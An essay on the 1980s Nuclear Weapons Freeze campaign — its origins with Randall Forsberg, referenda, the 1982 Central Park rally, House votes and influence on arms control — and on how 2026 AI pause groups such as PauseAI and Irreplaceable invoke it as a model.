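# The 1980s Nuclear Freeze campaign as a model for AI pause advocacy

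## What the Nuclear Freeze campaign asked for and what it won

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Its advocates usually mean an international halt that would last until developers can show that the next systems are safe. Some look for a precedent in the American peace movement of the early 1980s. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) recommends that movement as a model in *Freeze AI!* because it brought ordinary voters into a weapons debate that specialists had long kept to themselves.

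The Freeze refers to the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign and the wider American movement around its demand, from about 1980 to 1987. The movement asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was bilateral, meaning it would bind both countries rather than only the United States. It also went further than most arms control agreements, which limit or reduce weapons but in many cases let both sides keep making new ones.

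### The arms race around 1980

During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their long-range weapons. SALT I (1972) capped the number of missile launchers on each side. SALT II lowered the overall ceiling and restricted some technical improvements. The two countries' leaders signed it in June 1979, but it never took effect. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, traces the breakdown to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, after which President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to suspend consideration of the treaty.

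In late 1977, the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a mobile missile able to reach Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to station hundreds of American Pershing II and cruise missiles in five European countries unless Moscow cut back its own. Carter was also pressing for the MX, an intercontinental missile with ten warheads that could each strike a different target. Critics of these programs worried most about accuracy, because a missile precise enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos gives both sides a reason to fire first in a crisis.

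Ronald Reagan, who became president in January 1981, had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated. That October he announced a program of bombers, submarines, MX missiles and other strategic forces, projected to cost about $180 billion over six years. Talks with Moscow on long-range weapons, which Reagan renamed START, did not open until June 1982. In the meantime, officials frightened people with their talk of nuclear war. The historian Bradford Martin recounts in *Calling to Halt* that Reagan speculated aloud that a limited exchange of battlefield nuclear weapons could take place without escalating, and that Secretary of State Alexander Haig mentioned a NATO option of exploding a warhead as a "demonstration." A defense official said the country could recover from all-out nuclear war in two to four years if people had enough shovels to dig shelters.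 By April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists, in *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness*, ironically credited the administration with the revolt against the arms race.

### Forsberg's proposal

The proposal is older than the Reagan presidency. Randall Forsberg had started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, where she learned that talks on a nuclear test ban had broken down in 1963 because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. She wondered why they hadn't settled on five. By 1979 she was a doctoral student in arms control at MIT, and the main American peace groups were already promoting a unilateral moratorium on nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* (2010), she told them in a speech that December to make it bilateral,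 and said that the great majority of Americans would agree with them if they did.

She published the four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980 with three religious and pacifist organizations. Its central request was for "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons", and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. According to the Call, the two countries already held some 50,000 nuclear weapons and planned to build 20,000 more.

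*The Nuclear Freeze*, a 1985 chapter from the National Academies, describes how the freeze would have worked. The United States and the Soviet Union would stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, assembling warheads, and testing or building nuclear missiles. They could repair the weapons they had or replace them with the same type, but they could not modernize them. The freeze would not have covered submarines, as long as any new ones carried existing missiles. The two countries would negotiate reductions later.

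The campaign demanded a halt to the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Without tests, neither side could develop a significantly better weapon. Production had to stop because a ban on deployment alone would have let either side build up a stockpile and field it quickly if the agreement collapsed. In *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* (*Scientific American*, 1982), Forsberg also argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify. Opponents disputed this because factories are harder to watch than launchers.

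The idea of freezing the arms race predated Forsberg. In 1964 the United States proposed a partial freeze on strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused, saying it would be stuck in second place. Reagan made the same objection in 1982, this time on behalf of the United States. Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, offered a freeze amendment during the SALT II debate in 1979. Forsberg's version was broader and written for a different audience. The Call argued that most people stay away from campaigns against a single weapon because those campaigns involve technical arguments and ask only one side to give something up. She later told Time, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people."

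Forsberg and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, planned the campaign in stages from 1980 to 1984. It would first win over the peace groups, then the large interest groups, then "Middle America" through public education, and only then take the issue into elections. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class." At its first national conference, in March 1981, some activists argued for a broader attack on militarism and American intervention abroad, but the conference kept to the single demand. The organizers also turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put the headquarters in St. Louis.

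### Town meetings, referenda and the rally

In western Massachusetts, Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, and other local activists collected more than 12,000 signatures to put the Freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in November 1980. The movement's national leaders thought this was premature, but about 59 percent of voters said yes, and the measure carried 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. The results were early evidence that people could vote for both the Freeze and Reagan, who won the presidency on the same day. Henry Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study of the movement and the Reagan White House, that the Freeze passed in 30 of the 33 western Massachusetts communities that Reagan carried.

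Sixteen towns in Vermont and New Hampshire followed in March 1981. A year later, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the Freeze. In Cornwall, the item came up between a new firehouse furnace and land for a parking lot. Opponents at these meetings often objected less to the Freeze than to a town advising a president on foreign policy.

In the fall of 1982, the Freeze question appeared on ballots in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, by Wittner's count. It passed in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Wisconsin voted in September and the rest in November. Lowenthal and Freedman count only the November votes, evidently by a narrower rule, and list 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots. By either count, the Freeze won about nine times in ten. Roughly a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on it, in what Wittner calls the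 largest referendum on a single issue in the country's history. Some 18 million people did vote on it, about 60 percent of them in favor.

California was the closest of the big contests, at 52 to 48 percent, and organizers there worded the measure carefully to appeal to moderate voters. Harold Willens, a businessman who financed much of the California campaign, pressed for language assuring voters that the United States would verify Soviet compliance. He also had a passage removed that would have redirected weapons money to social needs, because polling suggested it could lose nearly 10 percent of the vote. The final measure instructed the governor to write to federal officials urging a freeze. State measures could only make requests like this, since states do not make treaties.

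On June 12, 1982, between the Vermont meetings and the fall ballots, demonstrators marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York during a UN session on disarmament. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000, while Wittner says nearly a million. Both describe it as the largest such gathering in American history up to then. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the US and Soviet missions to the UN.

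National polls found similar support. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 had 74 percent in favor of a verifiable bilateral freeze and 18 percent against, and five polls in 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against. But support depended heavily on the wording. In one New York Times/CBS poll, 72 percent supported a freeze, but the numbers roughly reversed when the question supposed that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. In a Newsweek poll from the spring of 1982, 43 percent had not heard of the campaign. Some of the movement's own leaders thought their support was broad but shallow. The polls seem to bear them out, since most people liked the idea on the assumption that the two sides were about even, and Reagan denied that they were.

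Organized support for the Freeze was stronger. The National Council of Churches, the main non-fundamentalist Protestant denominations, and the Synagogue Council of America all endorsed it. In May 1983 the Catholic bishops voted 238 to 9 for a pastoral letter calling for a halt to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. Lovely, drawing on Maar's history *Freeze!* (2022), reports that religious groups were the movement's most important backers. Twenty-five national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, also joined, even though American labor had been fairly hawkish through the Cold War. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which the pediatrician Helen Caldicott had helped revive, showed audiences what a single bomb would do to San Francisco. Retired admirals and William Colby, a former director of the CIA, publicly supported the Freeze. By November 1983,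 more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it.

### The votes in Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution on March 10, 1982, with an identical one in the House. It called for the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze, and then pursue reductions. Reagan backed a rival text from Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner that put reductions to equal levels first and a freeze afterward. The two sides disagreed about the order because Kennedy and Hatfield's side believed the arsenals were roughly equal, so a halt would be fair, while Reagan's side believed the Soviets led in important categories and a halt would make that lead permanent. The reductions-first version would also let the United States keep building its new weapons during the talks.

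In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 28 to 8. On August 5 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace its text with the reductions-first version, then passed the replacement by 273 to 125. Histories of the movement usually describe the 204 to 202 vote as the narrow defeat. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed.

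According to Martin, supporters of the Freeze gained 26 votes in the House in the November elections. A new resolution reached the floor in March 1983, the month Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defense program. Robert Mackay wrote in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, a report for the magazine *Illinois Issues*, that the debate took 42 hours over six days. On May 4 the House passed the resolution by 278 to 149.

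By then opponents had amended it heavily. The most damaging change, which passed by 221 to 203, tied the freeze to reductions "within a reasonable, specified period of time." Both sides agreed that the freeze would lapse if the reductions did not follow. According to the roll-call database Voteview, in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, other clauses protected the modernization and deployment of American weapons until the two countries had ratified an agreement, preserved the NATO missile plan, and allowed the replacement of weapons one for one. Democrats celebrated because the text still put the freeze before the reductions. The House Republican leader, Bob Michel, said the "pure 'freeze'" had lost. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1983), the president welcomed the amendments and called the amended text too inconsistent to interpret.

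Much of the 42 hours of debate was about whether the resolution would bind the president, which it would not have. The Congressional Research Service explains in *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016) that a nonbinding measure records the opinion of one or both chambers and has no force in law. Such a measure can still signal a shift in American priorities to foreign governments and warn federal agencies that Congress may legislate next. The 1983 resolution named objectives for the START negotiators but did not withhold money or stop any weapon, and its text disclaimed any intrusion on the president's power to make treaties.

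Twenty days after its freeze vote, the House showed how little it felt bound by it. On May 24 it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX missile, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Congress had already appropriated the money but had withheld it pending a further vote. The Senate agreed by 59 to 39, which freed about $625 million. A freeze would have stopped the MX outright, yet at least 82 House members voted for both, since the freeze received 278 votes and the missile 239 in a chamber of 435 seats. Support for the MX weakened over the summer. In July an attempt to strike $2.6 billion for the first 27 production missiles failed by only 220 to 207, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983).

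On October 31, 1983, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to table the Freeze, killing it without a direct vote on its merits. Kennedy had offered it as an amendment to a federal debt ceiling bill. Supporters had not expected to win, but they wanted every senator on record before the election year.

### 1984 and after

At a national conference in December 1983, the campaign changed its approach and decided to ask Congress to suspend funding for warhead tests and for the testing and deployment of new ballistic missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Members of Congress who had voted for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile could no longer support both, and the number of supporters in Congress fell. By the spring of 1984, the Freeze had become one arms control proposal among several.

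The freeze did reach the Democratic platform in the summer of 1984. The platform promised that a Democratic president would begin temporary, mutual moratoria on inauguration day, starting with warhead tests and new strategic missiles, and then negotiate a comprehensive freeze. The nominee, Walter Mondale, had long supported the idea. Reagan beat Mondale in November, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

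Press coverage dropped sharply after 1983, and the movement shrank through the second half of the decade. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The campaign merged that year with SANE, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, and the combined organization survives as Peace Action.

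## What AI pause organizers take from the Freeze

In the fall of 2026, people who wanted to halt AI development cited the Freeze as proof that ordinary citizens can stop a technological race. Lovely made the case at length in The Nation that September. The article is advocacy, and most of its evidence is the history of the Freeze. Lovely opposes what he calls the "Obsoleting Project," the race among AI companies to replace people with machines. He argues that stopping those companies doesn't require inventing a new kind of politics, because Forsberg's movement already developed one.

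Lovely thinks the Freeze proposal caught on partly because it was simple, ambitious and bilateral, and partly because Reagan's militarism united people who otherwise had little in common, such as retired admirals and Hollywood celebrities, or labor unions and budget hawks. If that is right, a hostile government obstructs a movement but also brings it new members.

Speakers from pause groups talk mostly about human extinction, but Lovely wants a halt for a different reason. In Wiener's *AI* (2026), an October episode of The Nation's podcast, Lovely argued that the real threat is the replacement of human labor, not the destruction of humanity. People with either view can support a demand to freeze AI, just as both pacifists and admirals supported the original Freeze.

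The group Irreplaceable used the comparison to promote a national walkout on October 20, 2026. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026 to push for federal AI legislation. Irreplaceable's event page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled Central Park, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." It adds: "They walked out in 1982. Now it's our turn: Tuesday, October 20."

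The slogan is wrong about the rally, because June 12, 1982 was a Saturday and most of the people who marched to Central Park had no class or shift to walk out of. This matters a little when comparing crowds, since people who join a Tuesday walkout miss class or lose some pay. The figure of one million is also at the top of the range of estimates, which starts at about 750,000. But the argument depends on the sentence about Washington and Moscow, which says that one event followed another without showing that the first caused the second.

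The organizers also quote people inside the AI industry who partly agree with the protesters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that developers must improve their models more slowly. In the early 1980s, by contrast, the alarming quotations came from officials who made nuclear war sound survivable.

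In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in National Review on December 1, Rothman (2026) responded to a November 30 Semafor story about an anti-AI group's new campaign. Rothman, who thinks the Freeze is a poor model, wrote that the most uncompromising opponents of AI had settled on it as their guide to success.

Other organizers draw on the Cold War without mentioning the Freeze. On April 13, 2026, Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, spoke at a rally in front of the Capitol. In the speech, which he published as *A future worth fighting for*, he cited two nuclear precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban aboveground nuclear tests after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They later banned intermediate-range missiles, after Carl Sagan and other scientists had warned of nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities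 could cause. De Simone credited the scientists' warning and the diplomats, but did not mention the mass movement of the 1980s.

Joep Meindertsma founded the international group PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The group's strategy page, *Theory of Change*, cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It, too, leaves out the Freeze. People at PauseAI may have invoked the movement elsewhere, but neither De Simone's speech nor the strategy page depends on it, so a finding that the Freeze achieved nothing would not undermine either argument.

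### The demands compared

The groups ask for different things under similar names.

| | The Freeze | PauseAI | Irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | Development of frontier AI | AI development, then any AI that poses existential risks |
| Whom it would bind | The United States and the Soviet Union | All countries | Companies subject to American law |
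| What comes next | Negotiated reductions | Development resumes once it is safe and under democratic control | Binding rules on AI companies |
| Means | A bilateral agreement | A treaty or a halt in the chip supply chain | Federal legislation by January 1, 2030 |

PauseAI's organizers don't expect any company or country to pause alone, because of competition. They argue that a company with the best model can charge far more for it, and that governments expect economic and strategic power from being ahead. Anyone who stopped alone would give up these advantages, so the organizers want an international halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely.

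AI pause organizers describe two ways to achieve a halt. A small group of countries could start a treaty, probably at a summit, and others could join later. The halt could also come through the supply chain. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips that developers use to train AI, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so halting work at any of the three companies would stop the industry. PauseAI calls the second route unilateral, but it would affect developers everywhere, whereas an American halt in warhead production would have had no such effect on the Soviet Union.

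Forsberg's reason for a mutual halt had more to do with persuasion, since she thought most people stayed away from campaigns that asked only their own side to give something up. PauseAI's reason has more to do with incentives, but its demand has the same advantage in an argument because it already answers anyone who asks about the other side. The group does not hold its supporters strictly to that demand. According to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, it backs members whose positions range from more regulation to a complete end to AI development.

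Unlike Forsberg, Irreplaceable calls for a pause without asking other countries to join it. Before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the students' demand as a national freeze with greater public oversight. An invitation to a workshop at MIT, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), described it as a pause in AI development until there is a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Neither version asks anything of another country, and the group's longer program, *Our Plan*, has no step for bringing in other governments. The demand is close to the unilateral moratorium that Forsberg talked the peace groups out of in 1979.

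Irreplaceable also makes more demands than the Freeze, which kept to one and even left social spending out of its California measure. Its organizers sum up their aims as "a say," "a stake" and "a slowdown," and they tie only the slowdown to existential risk. The other two are about who decides how companies use AI and who profits from it. At the San Francisco rally, some signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Irreplaceable is betting that anger about layoffs, electric bills and children's safety will combine into one movement. That isn't a lesson from the Freeze, but it may suit AI, since a layoff or a data center is closer to most people's lives than a missile silo was.

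The timetable is closer to the Freeze's. Irreplaceable wants to build a base in 2026. In 2027 it wants labor, consumer, child safety and climate organizations and faith leaders to write a shared federal agenda together. It plans to press every politician for an endorsement during the 2028 elections, then press a new president and Congress for legislation in their first hundred days in 2029. Forsberg and Sommaripa also planned about five years ahead and intended to organize groups before turning to elections. The coalition so far is narrower than the one they aimed for. The first version of the walkout's page listed 18 partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, Public Citizen and National Nurses United. The list is mostly progressive and lacks the churches that mattered so much to the Freeze.

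### The size of the protests

AI protests have been small. About 60 people joined a PauseAI protest against Google DeepMind, which PauseAI accused of breaking promises about risk assessment when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. De Simone counted close to 100 people at a rally at the Capitol in April 2026. The rally accompanied a conference at which dozens of volunteers from 18 states met their members of Congress to ask for a treaty.

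The October 20 walkout was more widespread. KQED reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at the State University of New York's Purchase campus. Students were evidently the core of the effort, since 19 of the 22 planned sites listed in a later version of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* were campuses.

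These local reports are too few to give a national total, but they suggest its order of magnitude. If each of the 50 places had drawn 100 people, roughly four times the San Francisco crowd, the total would have been 5,000, less than 1 percent of even the low estimate for Central Park.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irreplaceable, which was about two months old, because the Central Park rally came more than two years after Forsberg published her Call. The Freeze of 1980 is a better match. At that point the movement consisted mainly of existing peace groups and some activists in western Massachusetts. Even so, the Massachusetts activists won their first ballot measure within seven months of the Call. And PauseAI has been organizing since 2023, so being new can't explain all of the gap.

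Money may explain some of it. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI says it has had $600,000 in total resources since 2023 and has used them to build a presence in more than 15 countries and a community of thousands of supporters and volunteers. Vael Gates, who founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

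Gates also thinks the window for slowing AI down is probably short, and that new money would help on a scale of weeks rather than months. If Gates is right, a movement could repeat the Freeze faithfully and still be too late. The INF Treaty came five years after the Central Park rally, and Irreplaceable's own plan runs to 2030.

### The argument in four premises

The appeals to the Freeze differ in what they emphasize, but together they amount to an argument with four premises:

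1. A simple demand for a mutual halt can win mass support.
2. Mass support can move a hostile government.
3. Governments that a movement has moved can reach agreements that hold.
4. AI is similar enough to nuclear weapons for this to happen again.

The Freeze's ballot results are good evidence for the first premise, as long as the premise keeps the word "mutual". Support for the Freeze collapsed when pollsters asked people to suppose a Soviet advantage, so an AI campaign for a national halt can't simply cite those results as evidence of its own support. Holding an opinion is also different from acting on it. PauseAI's organizers write that most people already want AI to slow down, but this agreement has not produced a pause, which the organizers blame on competition and a missing sense of urgency.

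Irreplaceable's sentence about Washington and Moscow combines the second and third premises. Both are historical claims that depend on how events would have differed without the movement. A rally in 1982 may have contributed a great deal to a treaty signed in 1987, or nothing. De Simone's speech avoids this problem because it relies only on the claims that rival governments can make agreements when the alternative is catastrophe, and that AI is a similar case. On the fourth premise, Lovely begins by granting that AI is in many ways unprecedented, then argues that the way to stop it need not be unprecedented.

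Organizers can draw a strong or a weak conclusion from the Freeze. The strong conclusion is that a movement can win a pause, which requires all four premises to hold. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to put the chance of all four at about 24 percent. The strong conclusion also goes beyond the precedent, because the campaign never won a freeze. At most, its history could show that a movement demanding a halt helped bring about some other agreement.

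The weak version of the lesson is that a movement draws attention to an issue and builds public support that insiders can use. PauseAI reports that at a conference it held at the European Parliament, a member told its organizers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. The group presents this kind of support as its contribution to the rest of the AI safety field. In this version, outside pressure through protest, ballots and mass organizing works alongside people who advise governments from within.

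This version of the argument assumes much less about what the Freeze achieved. It requires a demand that many people will support, and politicians who already partly agree and will act once voters back them. It does not require winning over an opponent like Reagan. It also depends less on AI resembling missiles, because it is mostly a claim about how elected officials respond to voters.

Public support for a movement doesn't determine how political insiders use that support. In May 1983 many House members voted for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile. They could tell their voters they had supported the Freeze, and the missile went ahead.

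## Did the Freeze change arms control?

Public support alone did not commit the government to anything, but the movement may still have changed arms control. No nuclear talks were under way when Reagan took office. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed the INF Treaty and START I, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear arsenals.

The Freeze changed arms control only if events would have gone differently without it. A memo showing that officials were worried about protesters is not by itself evidence of an effect, since officials can worry and still carry on as planned.

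### Reagan's words and offers

The freeze campaign worried the White House. Maar found memos at the Reagan Library showing that the national security adviser, William Clark, thought in April 1982 that the freeze might be "the most important national security opportunity and challenge" of the administration. On April 16 an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the issue could soon crowd out almost everything in public debate except jobs. He advised against mocking people whose views might have moral roots. Another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze."

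The next day, April 17, Reagan said in a radio address that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought." He told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Only six months earlier, he had speculated in public about a limited nuclear war in Europe. Ground Zero Week, a program of teach-ins and vigils in 650 communities, began the day after the address. The timing of the address is hard to explain without the movement, although Reagan still opposed a freeze.

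The Freeze's effect on Reagan's offers is less clear. On May 9 he proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, with no more than half of them on land-based missiles. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, so the proposal would have forced it to rebuild its arsenal. The journalist Strobe Talbott suggested that START should be called "STALL." Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who writes that most observers saw Reagan's early proposals as attempts to stalemate arms control.

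The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf gives the movement more credit, arguing in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped push the Reagan administration into the START talks. But the administration had announced those talks in the fall of 1981, before the Freeze was a national force, so the movement could have sped them up but is less likely to have caused them.

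*Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) is more skeptical, arguing that Reagan saw the Freeze as a domestic political hurdle and not as something that affected his foreign policy. In March 1982 Reagan said that a freeze did not go far enough, then two weeks later that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. His advisers discussed presenting him as a peacemaker but never considered supporting the movement's proposal. They also tried to split its religious supporters from its secular organizers by talking about abortion and school prayer. In a December 1982 memo quoted by Maar, "THE ABORTION ISSUE" is given as the solution to the Catholic bishops.

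Reagan also had his own reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons. As an actor in 1945, he belonged to a group that favored abolishing them. Peterson says he kept that hope as president and believed that an American buildup would lead Moscow to accept deep cuts. Maar objects that historians who portray Reagan as a nuclear abolitionist neglect domestic politics. Both could be right, because a president who already disliked nuclear weapons would have found it easier to give the public some of what it wanted.

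In a speech on January 16, 1984, Reagan took a warmer tone toward the Soviet Union and called for dialogue and a better working relationship. In *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), the political scientist Beth Fischer dates his change of course to this speech. Gorbachev did not take power until March 1985, so he could not have caused the change. Fischer attributes it mainly to Reagan's growing fear of an accidental nuclear war, not to public opinion.

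Several events in 1983 gave reason to fear nuclear war. As History News Network recounts, the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, killing 269 people. In October, Reagan received a detailed briefing on American plans for nuclear war. In November, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed."

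Maar treats the film as part of the same wave of public concern as the Freeze, which complicates Fischer's explanation. If the film changed Reagan's mind, the movement may deserve some indirect credit. But in the same diary entry Reagan resolved to "do all we can to have a deterrent," which was already his policy.

One remark connects Reagan's hopes of abolishing nuclear weapons to political pressure. In October 1983, according to the memoirs of Secretary of State George Shultz, Reagan said that if arms control remained an issue, maybe he should go see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, "and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons." The idea was his own, but political pressure seems to have affected when he considered acting on it.

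### The MX, the build-down and SDI

The movement's most tangible effect may have been on the MX missile. In December 1982, a month after the Freeze referenda, Congress refused to fund its production. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history, but acknowledged that Congress had only delayed the funding.

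But the MX also lacked a convincing basing plan that would let it survive a Soviet attack. Reagan's latest proposal, "dense pack," would have placed the missiles close together, on the theory that the first incoming warheads to explode would destroy the ones behind them. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. A member of Congress could have voted against the MX that December for reasons unrelated to the Freeze.

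The administration saved the MX missile partly by offering Congress more arms control. In early 1983 Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn promoted a "build-down," under which a country would retire more than one old warhead for each new one it deployed. Reagan added a version to his START position that October. As a substitute for a freeze, the build-down would have reduced warhead numbers while still allowing new weapons. It gave moderates an arms control proposal they could support while voting for the MX.

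David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how politicians absorbed the movement. Reagan's policies had shut out people who favored arms control, and many of them turned to the Freeze. They had less reason to stay once the government made arms control respectable again. Maar makes a related argument, that politicians used the popularity of the Freeze to win elections and then diluted it. On this view, the movement affected policy, but its allies accepted much less than it had asked for.

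In 1985 Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles in existing silos. Carter had planned 200, and Reagan had asked for 100 in 1983. The defense analyst Peter Huessy writes that Reagan and Congress rejected the Freeze and "fully modernized" the nuclear force, which is mostly right but leaves out these cuts. The Freeze probably deserves some of the credit for them, because it made voting against the missile politically safer. The unresolved problem of how to base the missile also explains a good deal of the reduction.

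SDI may have been partly an answer to the movement too. Reagan announced the program on March 23, 1983, while the House was considering the freeze resolution. Peterson describes it as part of a frontal assault that the White House decided on after its losses in the 1982 midterms. The assault also included the "evil empire" speech of March 8, in which Reagan asked evangelicals to reject the Freeze. Maar thinks SDI took away the movement's momentum. Reagan was offering protection from nuclear weapons that didn't depend on trusting the Soviets, so a voter frightened of nuclear war no longer had to choose between the Freeze and the arms race.

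Reagan had wanted a defense against missiles since before he became president, so the Freeze cannot fully explain the Strategic Defense Initiative. It probably influenced the program's timing and the way he sold it, which would mean the campaign helped start a new weapons program.

### The zero option and the INF Treaty

On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its new Pershing II and cruise missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and older intermediate-range missiles. European protesters influenced the offer much more than American ones did. *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026) recounts that hundreds of thousands of Europeans were by then demonstrating against the new missiles. The Freeze had so far won votes only in some New England towns.

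Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to give up missiles they already had in exchange for NATO cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed. An offer Moscow was sure to refuse could still be useful, since it would make the Soviets look responsible for the deployments. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983 despite the protests, and the Soviets walked out of the talks.

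Gorbachev accepted a version of the offer six years later. The INF Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It did not require either side to destroy the warheads.

The European movements can claim influence over these terms. If Reagan made the offer to calm European opinion, their protests helped produce a proposal that he could not easily withdraw once Gorbachev accepted it. The columnist Krauthammer (2004) draws the opposite lesson in *Critics' praise of Reagan rings hollow*, arguing that Reagan, with the support of Margaret Thatcher and Helmut Kohl, ignored enormous demonstrations, deployed the missiles and forced the Soviets to dismantle theirs.

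These accounts are partly compatible, since the protests could have shaped the offer while the deployments gave Moscow a reason to accept it. The American Freeze plays little part in either account. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe but left the SS-20s in place until the two sides negotiated reductions. The treaty that organizers now cite as a success went further than the Freeze on these missiles, and Reagan reached it after deploying weapons that the movement wanted to stop.

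### The scientists and Gorbachev

American activists had a more direct connection to Moscow through scientists. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes this connection from the perspective of three physicists who took part. After Reagan announced SDI, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov organized a committee of scientists to talk to Americans about arms control. The committee wrote an open letter asking whether American scientists still opposed missile defenses. Frank von Hippel and the director of the Federation of American Scientists replied that they did. Von Hippel chaired the federation and had co-written an article on the freeze. The two sides began visiting each other.

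Velikhov traveled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and was already a close adviser when Gorbachev took power the next March. Gorbachev's first arms control initiative was a unilateral halt to underground nuclear tests, starting on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He had planned to end it that December but extended it through 1986, though Reagan did not join.

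A test moratorium needs a way to detect cheating. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his organization and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations around both countries' test sites. Velikhov, the academy's vice president, got approval over a weekend and signed the agreement. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on July 9. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than the seismometers normally used to study earthquakes, which helped them tell explosions from earthquakes. They also set off chemical explosions to calibrate their readings for the rock near the test sites.

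The results reached Congress quickly. In August 1986 the House passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. This proposed mutual halt to one part of the arms race was much closer to the original Freeze than anything in the INF Treaty. But a moratorium took another six years to win enough support in the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The law also required negotiations on a complete test ban.

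There is a strong case that scientists influenced arms control, because names, dates and an agreement link a workshop to a test site. The case that the mass movement did so is weaker. Von Hippel and colleagues begin their story with the Freeze, but SDI prompted the exchange of letters, and a few dozen well-connected people did most of the work. Gorbachev also didn't need much persuading. According to Physics Today (2013), he and his liberal advisers, including Velikhov, already wanted to end the nuclear arms race.

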